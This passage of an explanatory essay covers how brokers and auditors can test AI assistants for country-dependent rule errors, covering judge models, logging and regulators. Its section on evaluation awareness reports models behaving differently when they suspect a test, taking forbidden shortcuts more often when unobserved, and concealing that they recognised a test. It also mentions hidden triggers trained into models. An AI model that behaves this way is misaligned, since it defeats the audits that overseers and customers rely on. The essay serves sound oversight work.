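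Haiku's scores rose by 0.045 with Gemini as the judge and fell by 0.090 with GPT-5.4. If the same shifts applied to its conduct regulation score of 0.792, it would get 0.837 from Gemini and 0.702 from GPT-5.4, so it would pass with two of the judges and fail with the third. The ranking of the models barely changed between judges. A bank can therefore rely on such a test more for choosing between two assistants than for certifying one.

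If a pass mark is unavoidable, the rules should name the exact version of the judge, and the auditor should report the range across several judges. People can review the responses the judges disagree on. Ordinary code can replace the judge to check margins and required warnings.

An average is also the wrong measure for rules that a firm may never break. GPT-4o broke the hard rules in OpenAI's specification in 36.2% of individual tests, but broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. A broker can't offset an unlawful sale with good answers on other questions, so each of these rules needs its own limit.

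Using small models as judges makes the problem worse. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four that can run on a firm's own computer, which keeps customer data inside the firm. On 49 examples, they matched the reference verdicts between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the checklist questions reduced agreement by up to 25 points. Dussert treats disagreement between judges as a reason to involve a person, which seems better than letting models this small decide alone.

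### Finding conditions nobody declared

A broker may have good reasons to make its assistant behave differently by country, and it can declare these differences in a list. The list might include "don't offer share CFDs to US retail customers", along with the rule behind it and the date it took effect. The auditor then looks for differences that aren't on the list. A developer or operator may have added them deliberately, or the assistant may have picked them up unintentionally in training.

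Pairs of countries with the same law are the best place to look for undeclared conditions. Suppose the auditor asks "What is margin?" 200 times each for British and Singapore customers. The assistant mentions an offshore affiliate with higher leverage in 24 of the British answers but only two of the Singapore ones. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. Unless the broker has declared this difference, the auditor has found an undeclared condition that could send British customers away from their legal protections.

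The auditor has to allow for the number of comparisons. Even if the country had no effect, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about 22 of the 435 country pairs on each question. Retesting the flagged pairs with new wording removes most of these false alarms.

To find the cause, the auditor can switch off one part of the system at a time:

- If the difference disappears without the system prompt, the operator's instructions probably cause it.
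- If it disappears without retrieval, the assistant may be finding different web pages for each country.
- If it remains when the auditor queries the model alone, it probably comes from the weights.

An undeclared difference isn't always misconduct. The law may differ and the broker may have left the rule off its list, in which case the list needs correcting.

Outside testing can find a condition only if a test happens to trigger it. If the assistant promotes the affiliate only to British customers who write in Mandarin and hold more than $50,000, an auditor could send thousands of English prompts about small accounts and never see the promotion. The auditor therefore also needs the system prompts, the stored rules, the training data for any country adapter and the settings that send customers to different models. Research has shown that developers can train models to respond to hidden triggers.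 Jordan Taylor of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks auditors today can usually find deliberately hidden goals if the model is aware of them, partly by examining its internal workings.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these tests assume that the assistant treats the auditor as it treats a customer, and that assumption has become weaker. On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

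A model can suspect a test and still behave normally. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from the effect of that recognition on its behaviour. Only the effect matters directly for an audit. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

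A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task unrelated to finance, and peralice calls it very tentative.

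If an assistant broke financial rules five times as often with customers as in tests, which is about the ratio in that experiment, 1,000 tests without an error would support an upper limit of 1.5% on its error rate with customers, instead of 0.3%. The auditor can estimate the ratio by running the same country pairs with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the error rates differ, the test results are not a reliable measure of the error rate with customers. If the rates are the same, the test results may still be unreliable, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

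Asking the model isn't a reliable check. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise an evaluation.

Realistic prompts should help, so an auditor can take past customers' questions, remove personal details and change only the country, instead of inventing questions. Each prompt should start a new conversation with an empty memory, or the model may detect that someone has asked the same question about Britain and then about Singapore. The auditor can also grade a random sample of real conversations. If 2% of them contain an error that appeared in 0.1% of test answers, either the test questions were unrepresentative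 or the model behaved differently when tested, and the broker can't rely on the test in either case.

### What the log has to record

Grading real conversations requires a record of what the assistant knew and did. Suppose the woman, visiting Singapore, buys her CFD through a London broker on 4 December 2026. A useful entry might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Country facts | Home: UK. Account: UK. Current location: Singapore |
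| Evidence for them, and when someone last checked it | Home and account: broker's record, 12 March 2026. Location: her own statement, 4 December 2026 |
| Customer category | Retail |
| Rule and version | FCA minimum margin for share CFDs, 20%, with a copy of the text as stored that day |
| Fact date | 4 December 2026, the day of the order |
| Software | Versions of the model, system prompt, guard and rule engine |
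| Checks | Margin: passed. Loss warning: shown |
| Action | Order for 2,000 shares at $2 with $800 margin, submitted after she confirmed it |

If the customer complains two years later that the broker should have asked for less margin, the broker can use the log entry to show that it relied on her British account and not on her location. If the broker's address record was wrong, the entry shows which check produced the mistake. A log of the conversation alone would not contain this information.

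The log has to keep the answer itself, because running the model again may produce a different one, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Rhodes and Singer stored each response with the judge's full prompt and output, the model versions, the rule and a fingerprint of the test set. This let them use new judges without querying the tested models again. A broker that kept similar records could recheck old decisions if it found that a stored rule was wrong.

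Ordinary software should write the log entry, since a model's account of its reasons can be mistaken. The software should also record refusals and blocked orders, so that the auditor can find lawful requests that the assistant refused. Suspicious activity reports belong in a separate store that the assistant can't read.

### What supervisors ask for and offer

British firms can test an assistant with their regulator's help. The FCA's AI Live Testing, which it runs with a technical partner called Advai, is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the option of taking more, and promised an evaluation report after about twelve months. The first group was due to start in October 2025, and the FCA says the second could start testing in April 2026. Firms at an earlier stage can use the Supercharged Sandbox, whose second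 group gets access to Claude, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026).

These schemes would reach only 20 firms if each of the two groups had ten, while Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200. Lawyers told Law360 to expect supervision and enforcement. For firms outside the schemes, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the testing. After the Mills Review, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how its rules on senior managers' responsibility and on good outcomes for consumers apply to autonomous AI, but not to change them.

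Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. Under the guidelines, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each system could do, and test and monitor each one throughout its use. An inventory that listed the countries each assistant serves would be a natural place to declare country conditions.

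In the US, FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. For agents, it suggests considering how to track their actions and decisions. These records are close to the log above, but they leave out the customer's country and the evidence for it. An American broker with customers abroad would have to add those.

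The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. Dussert argues that a one-off audit can't satisfy this, because customers' questions and the model both change afterwards. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, and they cover uses such as credit scoring more clearly than an assistant that explains CFDs. The Act generally requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months. MiFID II requires investment firms to keep records of communications about client orders for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. A broker that deleted its assistant's logs after six months could still have the woman's order but no record of which country's rule the assistant had applied.

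The AI Act, the MAS proposal and the FINRA report don't set a maximum rate for country errors, so a firm has to choose its own limits and defend them. Each regulator also has authority over only one answer in a pair, so the FCA can confirm the British answer about losses but not the Singapore one, which only MAS can confirm. The two regulators announced a partnership on AI in finance in November 2025. If they published a shared set of paired questions, with each regulator checking its own country's answers, brokers in both countries could test their assistants against it, and each regulator could update its answers when its rules changed.
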